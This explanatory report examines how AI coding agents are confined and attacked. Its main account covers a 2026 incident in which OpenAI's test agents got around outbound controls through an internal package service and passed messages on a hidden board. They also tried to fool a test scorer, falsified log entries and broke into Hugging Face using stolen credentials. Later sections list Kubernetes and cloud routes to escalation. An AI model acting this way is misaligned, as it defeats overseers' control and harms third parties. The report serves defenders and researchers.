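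Files are a risk even if the agent only reads them, because an outside attacker can get in through material that the agent needs for its job. The organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, added a category for coding agents. Entrants had to break a security boundary through something they controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, while the agent was doing a common task. They demonstrated flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Anthropic has also fixed a flaw in earlier versions of Claude Code that let a malicious repository steal data, including the keys that customers use to pay for the model, before the user had said whether they trusted the project.

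A network connection may be the most dangerous opening in a sandbox. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, considers limits on agents' outbound network traffic mandatory. An open connection could let an attacker control the sandbox remotely and look for a way out of it, or copy data out.

### Keeping the openings few and narrow

Defenders of confinement accept that agents need such openings but argue that a company can choose them carefully and guard each one. Much of the NCSC's advice takes this approach, starting with denying network access by default and allowing only the connections a task requires. If an agent needs the wider internet, a proxy can hold any unexpected connection until a person approves it. For the riskiest work, the NCSC recommends no connection at all, with tools and information downloaded in advance. At the strictest level of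 its scale for network restrictions, even the model runs locally, so the agent doesn't need a connection to reach it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency also wants the agent's commands, the supporting services and the model to run separately where possible.

Treating the agent as untrusted also means limiting its credentials. Turner reports that each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, for as short a time as practical. A proxy can add credentials to the agent's requests so that the agent never sees them, much as Anthropic's redesigned hosting service does. PORTICO, a research system Rashidi describes, withdraws each permission when the agent finishes the subtask that needed it.

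Some of the problems above have fairly good solutions. An agent that has to start containers can do so inside a virtual machine, where elevated permissions give it control of only that machine. The security company CrowdStrike recommends a similar design in *Secure Agent Harness Execution*. Each harness gets its own virtual machine, and agents and the software they test run in containers inside it. The outermost layer gives them no general route to the internet or to neighbouring internal systems. A simulation replaces anything in the work that resembles a live system. CrowdStrike sells security products, but its design follows from the same principles as the public agencies' advice.

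The simulation is also the weakest part of this reply. A company can test an agent's hacking skills against a fake network, but it can't repair a live service by letting an agent fix a copy. Either the agent has to apply the fix to the live service, or a person has to understand what the agent did and apply it. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, advises organisations on how to contain agents under test and expressly excludes production systems. Its companion document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with the NCSC and other agencies, covers those systems and recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access. This is sensible advice, but whether companies can follow it depends on how much access the work requires, which Shlegeris and his critics couldn't settle.

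Guarding an opening also adds software to the boundary. A proxy that checks every request has to read whatever the agent sends, so a flaw in the proxy may be as useful to the agent as a flaw in the hypervisor. The argument for a proxy or package mirror is that it does one job, so a company can inspect it more closely than a whole operating system. That argument no longer holds if the company treats the proxy or mirror as ordinary internal infrastructure.

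### What researchers have measured

Rashidi's July 2026 survey covers 39 papers about the security of the environments where coding agents run. Five propose ways to isolate agents, and six propose systems of fine-grained permissions. The overhead looks tolerable. For IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's third-party apps apart, it was less than 30% for most of the queries its designers tested. One permission system cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. But its author assumed that nobody had compromised the system enforcing the policy, and an agent trying to break out would have good reason to attack that system.

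None of these papers compares isolation with permissions on the same attacks, so Rashidi can't say whether a virtual machine with a few openings would stop more attacks than a looser environment with precise permissions, or how much using both would help. The designers mostly tested their systems against attacks they made up themselves. Control of network traffic gets the most attention in official advice, but it is the main topic of only one paper. Rashidi didn't repeat any of the experiments, and he may have missed some work because he searched iteratively and didn't try to be exhaustive.

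The survey's most alarming figures are for *denylists*, the lists of forbidden commands that many developers give their agents. A denylist is a much cruder defence than a virtual machine. In a project called ShellSieve, researchers collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub, had a language model propose ways around them and tested the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. This is strong evidence against trying to name everything an agent mustn't do. It doesn't show that the NCSC's approach fails, because a rule that blocks everything except a few named connections has no such list to get around. But the developers who write denylists will also write the rules for the openings in a sandbox, and Rashidi found no study of how often they get such rules wrong.

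In another experiment in the survey, researchers gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted how often the agents took actions that nobody had asked for. With Claude Code, the rate was zero when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do, and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. The agents may well have had permission for every one of those actions. A sandbox, however strong, can limit how far the damage from such an action spreads, but it can't detect that the user didn't want the action.

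## The view that the difference ends once an intruder is in

An outside attacker who has stolen an engineer's password can open the same files and log in to the same machines as the engineer. This is why security teams have long told companies to *assume breach*, meaning to design the inside of a network as if someone hostile were already there. On this view, an AI agent inside the system is in the same position as an intruder who has already broken in, so a company that has prepared properly for intruders has also prepared for its agents.

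The argument is attractive because a company would only need to finish work on its internal network that it should have done anyway. The company wouldn't have to decide whether an agent is more like an employee or a hostile cloud customer, or develop a separate theory of AI security.

### Zero trust

Older company networks relied on a perimeter firewall to keep strangers out, and anyone who had logged in could reach a broad range of internal systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guide to the alternative, explains that this left little to stop an attacker who got through from moving laterally to other systems. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, coined the name *zero trust* for designs that trust nobody merely for being inside the network.

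The guide defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the company regards as compromised. *Least privilege* means that each person or program has only the rights required for its task. For each request, the system checks the requester's identity (authentication) and whether it may use the resource (authorisation). The check can take account of the device, the time, the location and the requester's past behaviour. Permission to use one resource doesn't extend to another, and the system can check again or cut the connection during a session.

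Rose and colleagues compare the old design to an airport where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. They call such an area an *implicit trust zone* and want companies to make it as small as possible by moving the checks closer to each resource. An inside agent starts beyond the checkpoint, a big advantage that becomes small if every gate has its own check.

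The guide also fits the argument well because it applies the same rules to people, applications and other non-human users, and covers stolen credentials and insider threats under a single heading. But it describes an ideal, and it predicts that most organisations will run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences.

### How human intrusions begin

Two annual reports give the best current figures on how outsiders get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, supplied the data. Its figures on entry come from about 20,000 of these breaches and leave out employees' errors and misuse. *M-Trends 2026* draws on the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. Its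 percentages cover only cases in which investigators could identify how the attacker got in.

| How the intrusion began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deceiving someone in a live conversation | 6% | 11% (voice only) |
| Using a foothold that another group had made | No separate figure | 10% |
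| Malicious insider | Excluded | 6% |

Stolen credentials therefore start roughly one intrusion in ten, down from 22% in Verizon's data and 16% in Mandiant's a year earlier. Part of Verizon's drop comes from its now counting deception in live conversations as a separate category. Without that change, its latest figure would have been 16%.

Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method in that comparison. Only a small share of breaches start with it, so many attackers evidently get in some other way and pick up passwords or keys once they are inside. The 39% figure supports the argument better than the entry figures do, because the argument is about what an intruder holds after the break-in.

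Some human intruders also start with the break-in already done. In 10% of Mandiant's cases, the intruder took over a foothold that a different group had made. Among ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment, the share was 30%. The executive edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), gives a median of 22 seconds before the second group had access, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Even without an AI agent inside, defenders who rely on stopping an attack between entry and serious damage have very little time.

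### What an intruder can reach afterwards

Companies already test their defences from an insider's starting point by giving hired hackers access to a machine on their network and letting them attack from there. Verizon calls these "assume compromise" exercises.

Verizon's contributors also mapped how permissions connect inside organisations. For example, an account may be able to change the settings of a group that controls a server where an administrator logs in. In 16% of the organisations, an attacker with a low-level account had at least an 80% chance of taking over an important administrator account or piece of infrastructure. This risk comes from the permissions, so it is much the same whether a careless employee, a thief or an agent is using the account.

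The remedies overlap for the same reason. Verizon sorted the ATT&CK techniques for gaining privileges and stealing credentials by the defences MITRE recommends. Restricting permissions helps against about 65% of them, and installing software updates against only about 10%. Updates matter more at the point of entry, where flaws in public-facing software let many outsiders in. An inside agent doesn't need that kind of entry, so a company that spends most of its security budget on preventing it gets little protection from its own agents.

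The argument that the same defences apply holds only if companies have them in place, and many don't. In the data on software flaws, 26% of organisations still had flaws from 2021 that could give an intruder more privileges, and 11% had such flaws from 2018.

Neither report uses a random sample. Verizon's team doesn't claim that the breaches it studied represent all breaches, and it warns that ransomware may be overrepresented because it has so many ransomware cases. Mandiant's data covers only the incidents it investigates. Both reports leave out intrusions that nobody discovered. They also mostly describe human attackers, and Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The reports can show how exposed a network is after entry, but not how often an agent would exploit that exposure.

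### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Investigators call the time between a break-in and its discovery *dwell time*. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The company attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, and cases of each had a median of 122 days. Intrusions involving one stealthy malware program lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they may have no record of how the intruder got in.

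The overall median probably makes defenders look better at finding intruders than they are. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and heard from an outside party in 34%. In the other 14%, according to Mandiant, the attackers told them. That share was 44% in ransomware cases, because attackers have to contact the victim to demand a ransom. An agent with a hidden aim would have no such reason to reveal itself, so the 122-day figure may be the better guide to how long a careful one could go unnoticed.

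The North Korean workers are the closest human parallel to an agent with employee-like access. They use stolen identities to get remote jobs, often in programming, while local accomplices look after the laptops their employers send. Verizon reports that most of the activity seemed to be aimed at earning salaries, and that some companies were surprised to learn that their top-performing recruits were among these workers. It estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that they number in the low thousands. They made up most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's investigations.

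These workers went unnoticed for as long as spies who mostly had to break in and hide. That is only weak evidence that a real job gives an attacker no better cover than a skilled break-in, because a worker who spends months writing ordinary code gives the security team much less to find than a spy who is copying documents.

### OpenAI's conclusion after the July incident

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" but significantly increase an attacker's capability. It still considers least privilege, separation between parts of a network and strong authentication vital, but no longer thinks a company should assume that any one of them will stop an attacker.

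OpenAI gives two main reasons. Agents search for gaps quickly and thoroughly, so they may find a single mistake in an otherwise well-configured system. They can also share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor when a security team assesses them separately. The company therefore wants several independent controls for each security goal, so that breaking one isn't enough. It also wants companies to attack their own systems continuously with their own AI agents, because any change staff make could accidentally open a gap.

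OpenAI expects outside attackers to start using groups of agents soon. If they do, an inside agent will no longer differ from an outside attacker in speed or numbers, and its starting position inside the system will be one of the few differences left.

The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security analysis, took a similar view in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The writer called the techniques mundane and said the operator's speed and autonomy were new. The writer also recommended familiar fixes, including short-lived credentials and closer monitoring of the accounts that programs use. The writer warned that such disclosures double as marketing for powerful models, and so did not simply accept OpenAI's account. However, OpenAI was still investigating at the time, and the writer had far less detail than the company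 later published.

Familiar techniques, used fast enough, can still defeat established defences. A response team that takes two days to investigate an alert may cope with an intruder who works by hand, but may be too late to stop agents that try hundreds of routes overnight.

### Where the two positions stay apart

The argument holds up well for what an attacker can reach after entry, but less well for authentication, which is half of what zero trust checks. An attacker who steals an engineer's password may fail because he is using an unfamiliar laptop or can't supply a second proof of identity. An inside agent that misuses its own access sends its request from the expected machine, with a credential its operator gave it. Stronger authentication can't stop it, because it isn't impersonating anyone.

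Authorisation is the one check left, and it protects the company only from actions outside the agent's permissions. If an agent steals a colleague's credential, it is in much the same position as an intruder who has stolen one, and the other checks become useful again. The argument is therefore strongest for agents with narrow permissions, which soon have to break a rule to do serious harm, and weakest for agents whose job already includes changing production code.

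Detection raises a similar problem. Zero-trust systems can look for departures from normal behaviour, which works well if someone uses an accountant's account to scan the network. Verizon notes that insider breaches are hard to detect as they happen because insiders often use access they were given for their jobs. It suggests reviewing the recent activity of people with sensitive access when they leave, a simple check that has uncovered numerous breaches. A company could do the same when it retires an agent, but any harm may have happened months earlier.

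OpenAI had a clear example of this problem before the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections, inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The same sweep from an unknown machine would probably have caused more alarm. Confusion was especially likely here because the agents' assigned work was hacking. A port sweep by an agent assigned to fix a billing page would have been much harder to explain.

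The biggest difference favours the defender. A company can end an agent's run, withdraw its credentials and stop the model everywhere the company runs it. If the company finds an outsider, it can close his connection and reset the stolen password, but he keeps his computers and everything he has learned, and he can try again the next day. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

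This power is useful only if someone decides to use it in time. OpenAI could have stopped the test for good in June, but didn't block it completely until 20 July. Even after stopping an agent, a company still has to search for what it left behind, as it would after a human break-in. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used it to regain administrator access.

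## One group of agents in both positions: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked one system from inside and another from outside within a week. They started inside OpenAI's test environment and found a way out to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face as outside attackers, with no authorised access. The incident is probably the best evidence so far on how the two positions compare, because the same models pursued much the same goal from each.

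OpenAI's technical report is the most detailed account. Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a long timeline on 27 July. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research wrote an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts, and used them to reconstruct the events of 7 to 13 July. All times below are in UTC.

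### What the agents had inside OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software weakness into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Some of the 898 tasks are probably impossible. Despite many attempts, 198 have never been solved by any model.

Each agent ran in one of OpenAI's test containers, with no direct connection to the internet. The containers could use a shared credential to reach the internal mirror, which was JFrog's package service, Artifactory. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another.

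Agents began misusing Artifactory months before the break-in. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that needed files from Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It attacked Artifactory to get online and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note there to ask whether anyone had a file that was missing from its task. Other agents found such notes and added to them, and the package service became an unofficial message board. They needed no exploit to use it this way because OpenAI had given them the credential. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them.

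OpenAI started training a new and unusually persistent experimental model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk the company gave at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to Artifactory and the messages there, and was evidently behind most of what followed.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and another flaw to gain administrator rights over the service. They kept those rights until 4 July, when their heavy use of Artifactory brought it down. The next day, responders found the compromise and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, blocked the functions the agents had abused and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

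The agents that escaped in July therefore had less access than the agents in June. They could still reach the package service, but OpenAI had taken away the credential that earlier agents had used to take it over.

### The route to the internet

These repairs soon failed. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt service, which had been running for less than two days.

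The following day, two agents separately gained root on the virtual machine around their sandbox. The second then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked it. It got out by exploiting Artifactory instead. The controls failed because Artifactory, which was on the approved side of the boundary, could be made to connect on the agent's behalf.

OpenAI first described this part differently. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models exploited the package service and then moved through the research environment "until the models reached a node with Internet access". This suggests that they had to take over other machines before they could get online. In its later report, OpenAI describes the package service itself as the way out. The report also describes agents moving through OpenAI's own cluster in an attack on 19 July, after the Hugging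 Face break-in. OpenAI states that its agents' attacks on its own infrastructure didn't contribute to that break-in. The later report is the better source because it draws on a longer investigation and gives a dated sequence of events.

On the first account, the agents needed a full intrusion into OpenAI to reach the internet, whereas on the second they needed flaws in one service that OpenAI had deliberately put within their reach. OpenAI's repairs fit the second account. It removed Artifactory from this environment, made every workload there run in a small virtual machine, and at first blocked all outbound access from them.

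The message board came back on 8 July too. Wijk and colleagues count more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July, and roughly 1,200 agents that had used it, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of these 1,200 went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers ran on the persistent research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Agents with impossible tasks used the board most. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on it were among the 198 that no model has solved.

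### A base on other people's machines

An outside attacker normally works from his own computer. These agents had a container in OpenAI's datacentre and an awkward connection through a package service, so they looked for a better place to work from.

The agents found an outside computer at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers was hosting an application there for CyberGym, another cybersecurity test, and had left it open to the internet. The agents exploited the application and gained root in the customer's container. They could then use the container to store tools, run commands and pass their traffic on to other sites. They hadn't rented a machine themselves or broken into Modal's platform.

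The two companies worked from different logs and date this step slightly differently. Hugging Face puts the first action it could recover at 02:28 on 9 July and the first root-level command on the outside machine at 04:01, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI says the agents were running code there from 08:30 and confirms root access at 11:34. By either account, the agents had their base well before they entered Hugging Face.

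The agents also used other people's accounts. On 9 July, they used a leaked credential from a public archive to take over an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and they kept files, more credentials and attack tools there. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the agents had used four accounts in this incident, each on a different service. They used one as a relay and staging area and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. They also used free public services, such as sites for pasting text and taking screenshots of web pages.

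Once the agents had a route out, they did this work, which ATT&CK calls resource development, in about a day. Most defenders would expect a confined agent to be bad at it. The agents needed no identity or budget of their own because other people had left a machine and several passwords unprotected.

### From a user's account to Hugging Face's clusters

Agents in several test runs had inferred that Hugging Face might host material about ExploitGym. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents seemed to care more about learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

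Some agents tried to open accounts at Hugging Face, but OpenAI hasn't seen evidence that any succeeded. At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and posted them to the message board. The credentials belonged to ordinary users, so they let the agents upload files but gave them no rights over Hugging Face's internal systems.

Uploading files was enough, however, because Hugging Face runs a public service that opens and processes the datasets its users upload. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent used a file-disclosure flaw to read the configuration of a production worker, one of the programs that process these datasets. The configuration included live credentials. At 16:07, an agent used a separate code-injection flaw to run a command on a worker. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

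When OpenAI announced the incident, it stressed that models could find new attack paths in real systems without access to the source code. The agents had no inside knowledge when they began, but they had some of the code to study before they ran their first command. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the first flaw also exposed the worker's own source code.

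The agents quickly gained access beyond the workers. By around midnight, an agent had root on the machine underneath one worker, and an agent had also taken a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines under a shared orchestration system. The tool listed about 54 destinations, and the credential gave administrator-level access to one cluster, though only to read its inventory. Early on 12 July, agents started their own containers in two connected clusters, and one of the containers had control over its host machine. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

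Permissions stopped some of the agents. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a worker and obtained temporary credentials, but the cluster denied its requests for wider information and stored secrets. Other agents succeeded by taking different routes. Because hundreds of agents were attacking and sharing results, Hugging Face had to block every route to stop them.

On the evening of 12 July, agents used a stolen key to connect their outside machine to Hugging Face's private network and soon downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's cloud services and internal messaging. On 13 July, they proposed a change to a private repository, which set off an automated job that ran their code. They closed the proposal, and nothing from it reached production. According to the passage Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets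 that seem connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions by the agents. Hugging Face reconstructed them mainly from logs on the outside machine, so the count leaves out most of what the agents did inside OpenAI. The count also includes preparation. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, before any agent had entered Hugging Face's production systems, and 7,677 on 11 July, the busiest day.

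Most of these actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). A human intruder who failed thousands of times would probably lose patience or change his plans. These agents lost little by failing, and after each attempt the other agents could learn what not to try.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI saw the first signs around 26 May, when an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents were gaining internet access the rules didn't allow.

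The port sweep on 27 June was a clearer warning. Responders worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network, but the run continued. The agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, but responders didn't discover this until the service failed a week later.

OpenAI writes that when it repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They fixed the flaw and restarted the tests.

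Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that it discovered the intrusion when this system connected several of them. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. According to the company's corrected figures, which Dubach reports, the campaign had lasted about four and a half days, around two and a half of them inside its systems. The agents had gained most of their further access over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

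When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. During its investigation, commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights, and responders began to shut down the ExploitGym runs. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and had found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same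 attackers, which OpenAI announced on 21 July.

OpenAI, which had the agents inside its systems, had evidence almost eight weeks before it understood what was happening. Hugging Face, which the agents attacked from outside, shut them out in two and a half days. Hugging Face had no innocent explanation for a stranger running code on its workers, whereas hacking was the agents' assigned work at OpenAI.

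OpenAI could also have had better evidence than Hugging Face. Its models write out their reasoning before they act, and the agents often discussed openly what they were trying to do. The victim of an outside attacker sees only the attacker's actions. At the time, OpenAI focused on monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents and paid less attention to research tests. It believes the system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues didn't assess it.

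### The two positions side by side

| | Inside OpenAI, getting out | Outside Hugging Face, getting in |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting access** | A container with a shell and an internal package service; a shared credential for that service until early July | No authorised access; 14 users' credentials found in public and a hijacked outside machine |
| **Information** | What they could inspect from the container, and other agents' notes | Public information and other agents' notes; then a worker's configuration and source code |
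| **Obstacles** | The sandbox, its virtual machine and outbound network controls | The limits of a user's account, restricted permissions on the workers, and a private network around the code |
| **Weaknesses used** | Several flaws in the package service | File disclosure, code injection and stored credentials |
| **Time** | 18 days from the first known attempt (8 May) to the first success; about a day after tests resumed on 7 July | About 30 hours from finding the credentials to running a command; under 13 more to administrative access across clusters |
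| **Detection** | Staff saw signs on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, but runs continued or resumed until 19 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it after about two and a half days |

In both positions, the agents got through a service that had to accept input from people or programs its owner didn't fully trust. OpenAI's package service took requests from every container, and Hugging Face's data service opened files from every user. Neither company could have closed its service without stopping useful work, at least in the short run.

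These attackers got through the outer defences that an inside agent skips surprisingly quickly. They took about 30 hours to get from a user's credentials to a foothold on a production worker. Counting from when they first regained internet access, they took less than four days, including the time they spent building a base. This supports the view that the starting point soon stops mattering, at least for attackers this capable and a target that lets strangers upload files. They would not necessarily get into a bank's payment system as quickly.

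What happened after entry is harder to compare. The closest match is the attack on OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. A monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to gain root on a machine that hosted Artifactory. They also read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and became administrators of the cluster. This looks faster than the escalation at Hugging Face, but the agents were already active before the alarm. Some ran on a different internal model, and they started with key material that earlier agents had left behind. One can say only that neither company's internal barriers held for a full day once the agents were attacking them in earnest.

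### Why it was not a controlled comparison

Almost everything changed at once in this incident, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. To measure that effect, a researcher would keep the target and the attackers the same and change only what the attackers could reach at the beginning.

The targets were different systems with different flaws. If Hugging Face's data service had run each file in a strong sandbox, the agents might have spent weeks outside the service, and the inside position would look far more valuable. JFrog's repairs aren't evidence of which target was weaker. Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's update listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI's staff, but OpenAI's models found some of these in a review after the incident, and Hugging Face's systems didn't go through the same review.

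OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' agents have. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the instructions and harness from one of its products. Removing the safeguards affected how willing the models were to attack from either position, not how able they were. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary company's agents would do this, but better evidence of what a criminal could do with a similarly capable model and no safeguards.

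Because the agents shared what they found, it is difficult to say what any one of them started with. An agent that joined the board on the afternoon of 11 July could use credentials, tools and a hijacked machine that others had obtained days earlier. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A lone agent in the same container might never have got out, or might have got out but run short of time at Hugging Face.

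The agents had more practice against OpenAI's systems from inside than against Hugging Face's from outside. OpenAI trained the main research model during weeks when agents could use Artifactory to reach the internet and communicate with one another. Some training tasks rewarded agents for getting around their environment's limits, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. When the agents encountered the rebuilt package service in July, they were looking for a new way to do something that had worked before. They had only a little practice against Hugging Face. In May, agents in unrelated runs had used exposed user credentials to create repositories and a web relay there. It is unclear how long a model new to both systems would have taken to get past either.

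The agents were not typical outsiders either. At first, they had to reach the internet through flaws in a package service, which is much less convenient than an ordinary connection. But OpenAI was paying for the computing power of more than a thousand agents that could work for days, which is more than most criminal groups can afford.

The records have gaps too. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied are missing a little activity, and about 7% contain entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments. The researchers relied on AI agents to read most of the material because there was so much of it, and those agents made mistakes. The main dates and the list of compromised systems are fairly reliable because two companies established them from separate logs. The number of agents involved and what each was doing at a given hour are estimates.

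## What the agent can reach: orchestration systems, credentials and shared services

OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a package service that every container could reach but outsiders on the internet could not. An ordinary cluster has several such interfaces. Engineers provide them because programs need them, and how much an agent can do with each one depends largely on how the engineers configured it.

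Kubernetes runs containers in *pods*, groups of one or more containers that share a private network address. A computer on the internet can't send a pod anything unless the operator opens a route, but other pods in the cluster can. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that, by default, a pod may open connections to anywhere and accept them from anywhere. Operators can restrict both with a *network policy*, a list of permitted connections, but the policy has no effect unless the cluster's networking software enforces it.

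### The control interface and the credential in each pod

People and programs control a Kubernetes cluster by sending requests to its *API server*, for example to start a pod, delete one or read a stored password. Many API servers aren't on the public internet, as Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* notes, so outsiders often can't reach them. Anuket's *Security Guidance*, from a project that writes cloud standards for telecoms companies, advises operators to accept connections to the API server only from trusted networks. This restriction does little against an agent in a pod, because pods are usually on a trusted network themselves and some of the programs in them have to talk to the API server.

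An agent that can reach an interface may still need credentials to use it. Each machine in a Kubernetes cluster runs a *kubelet*, a program that starts and controls the containers on that machine. The kubelet listens on all of the machine's network interfaces, but according to Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes security fundamentals part 2*, everything useful it offers requires valid credentials. An operator can undo this kind of protection by giving rights to callers without credentials. Anyone who can connect to the API server then has those rights, so Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends removing such rights where possible.

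Kubernetes gives each pod an identity, called a *service account*, and by default puts a credential for it among the container's files, where an agent may find it. A monitoring program might use this credential to list the pods it should watch. An agent can use it only for what the operator has permitted the account to do, and a coding sandbox usually needs no such permissions.

Some of these permissions are more powerful than they look. The Kubernetes documentation warns that anyone allowed to list a cluster's stored secrets can also read them. Anyone allowed to create pods in one division of a cluster can run a pod under any service account there, and so gains that account's rights. One permission that looks read-only lets its holder run commands in every pod on a machine, and the audit log does not record them. In each case, Kubernetes works as its developers intended, and the operator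 has misjudged what the permission includes.

Setting *automountServiceAccountToken* to false stops Kubernetes from putting a service account credential in the pod. A program that needs one can have its own account with few permissions. In newer versions of Kubernetes, a stolen credential expires after a while, and it stops working about a minute after the pod is deleted. Versions before 1.22 created long-lived credentials automatically.

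### The metadata service, host resources and internal stores

Cloud providers give a rented machine its settings at startup through an *instance metadata service*, at an address that works only from that machine. Google Cloud's *Protecting cluster metadata* explains that Google's Kubernetes service uses this data to configure the cluster's machines, and that operators should keep the sensitive parts away from the programs running on them.

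Pods run on those machines, so by default they can reach the service too. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that the service can contain the machine's cloud and kubelet credentials. Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster* says an attacker could use these to gain more rights in the cluster or to get into other services under the same cloud account. The agent could therefore get from a container to the company's cloud storage without breaking into anything in between.

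The second version of Amazon's instance metadata service is better protected against outsiders than against insiders. It requires the caller to obtain a session token first. An outsider typically reaches the service by tricking a public website into making a request for him, and many of the website flaws that allow this can't produce the type of request needed to get a token. But an attacker who can already run code in a container can make that request, as *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods* (2025) points out. The post recommends blocking the service's address with a network policy and giving each program its own cloud identity, so that it doesn't share the machine's. Microsoft's *Restricting cloud metadata API access* also mentions an Amazon setting that limits how many network hops the service's replies can travel, which can keep them from reaching a container.

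Operators can also give a container direct access to parts of the host machine. A program that collects logs may need access to one of the host's folders, and one that builds or tests containers may need the *runtime socket*, through which programs send commands to the container runtime. According to Kubernetes, anyone who can reach this socket can start new containers or interact with running ones. A container with unrestricted access to the host's files can read other containers' data and misuse the kubelet's credentials. The most careless choice is to run a *privileged* container, which has access to the host's devices and bypasses almost all of the usual restrictions.

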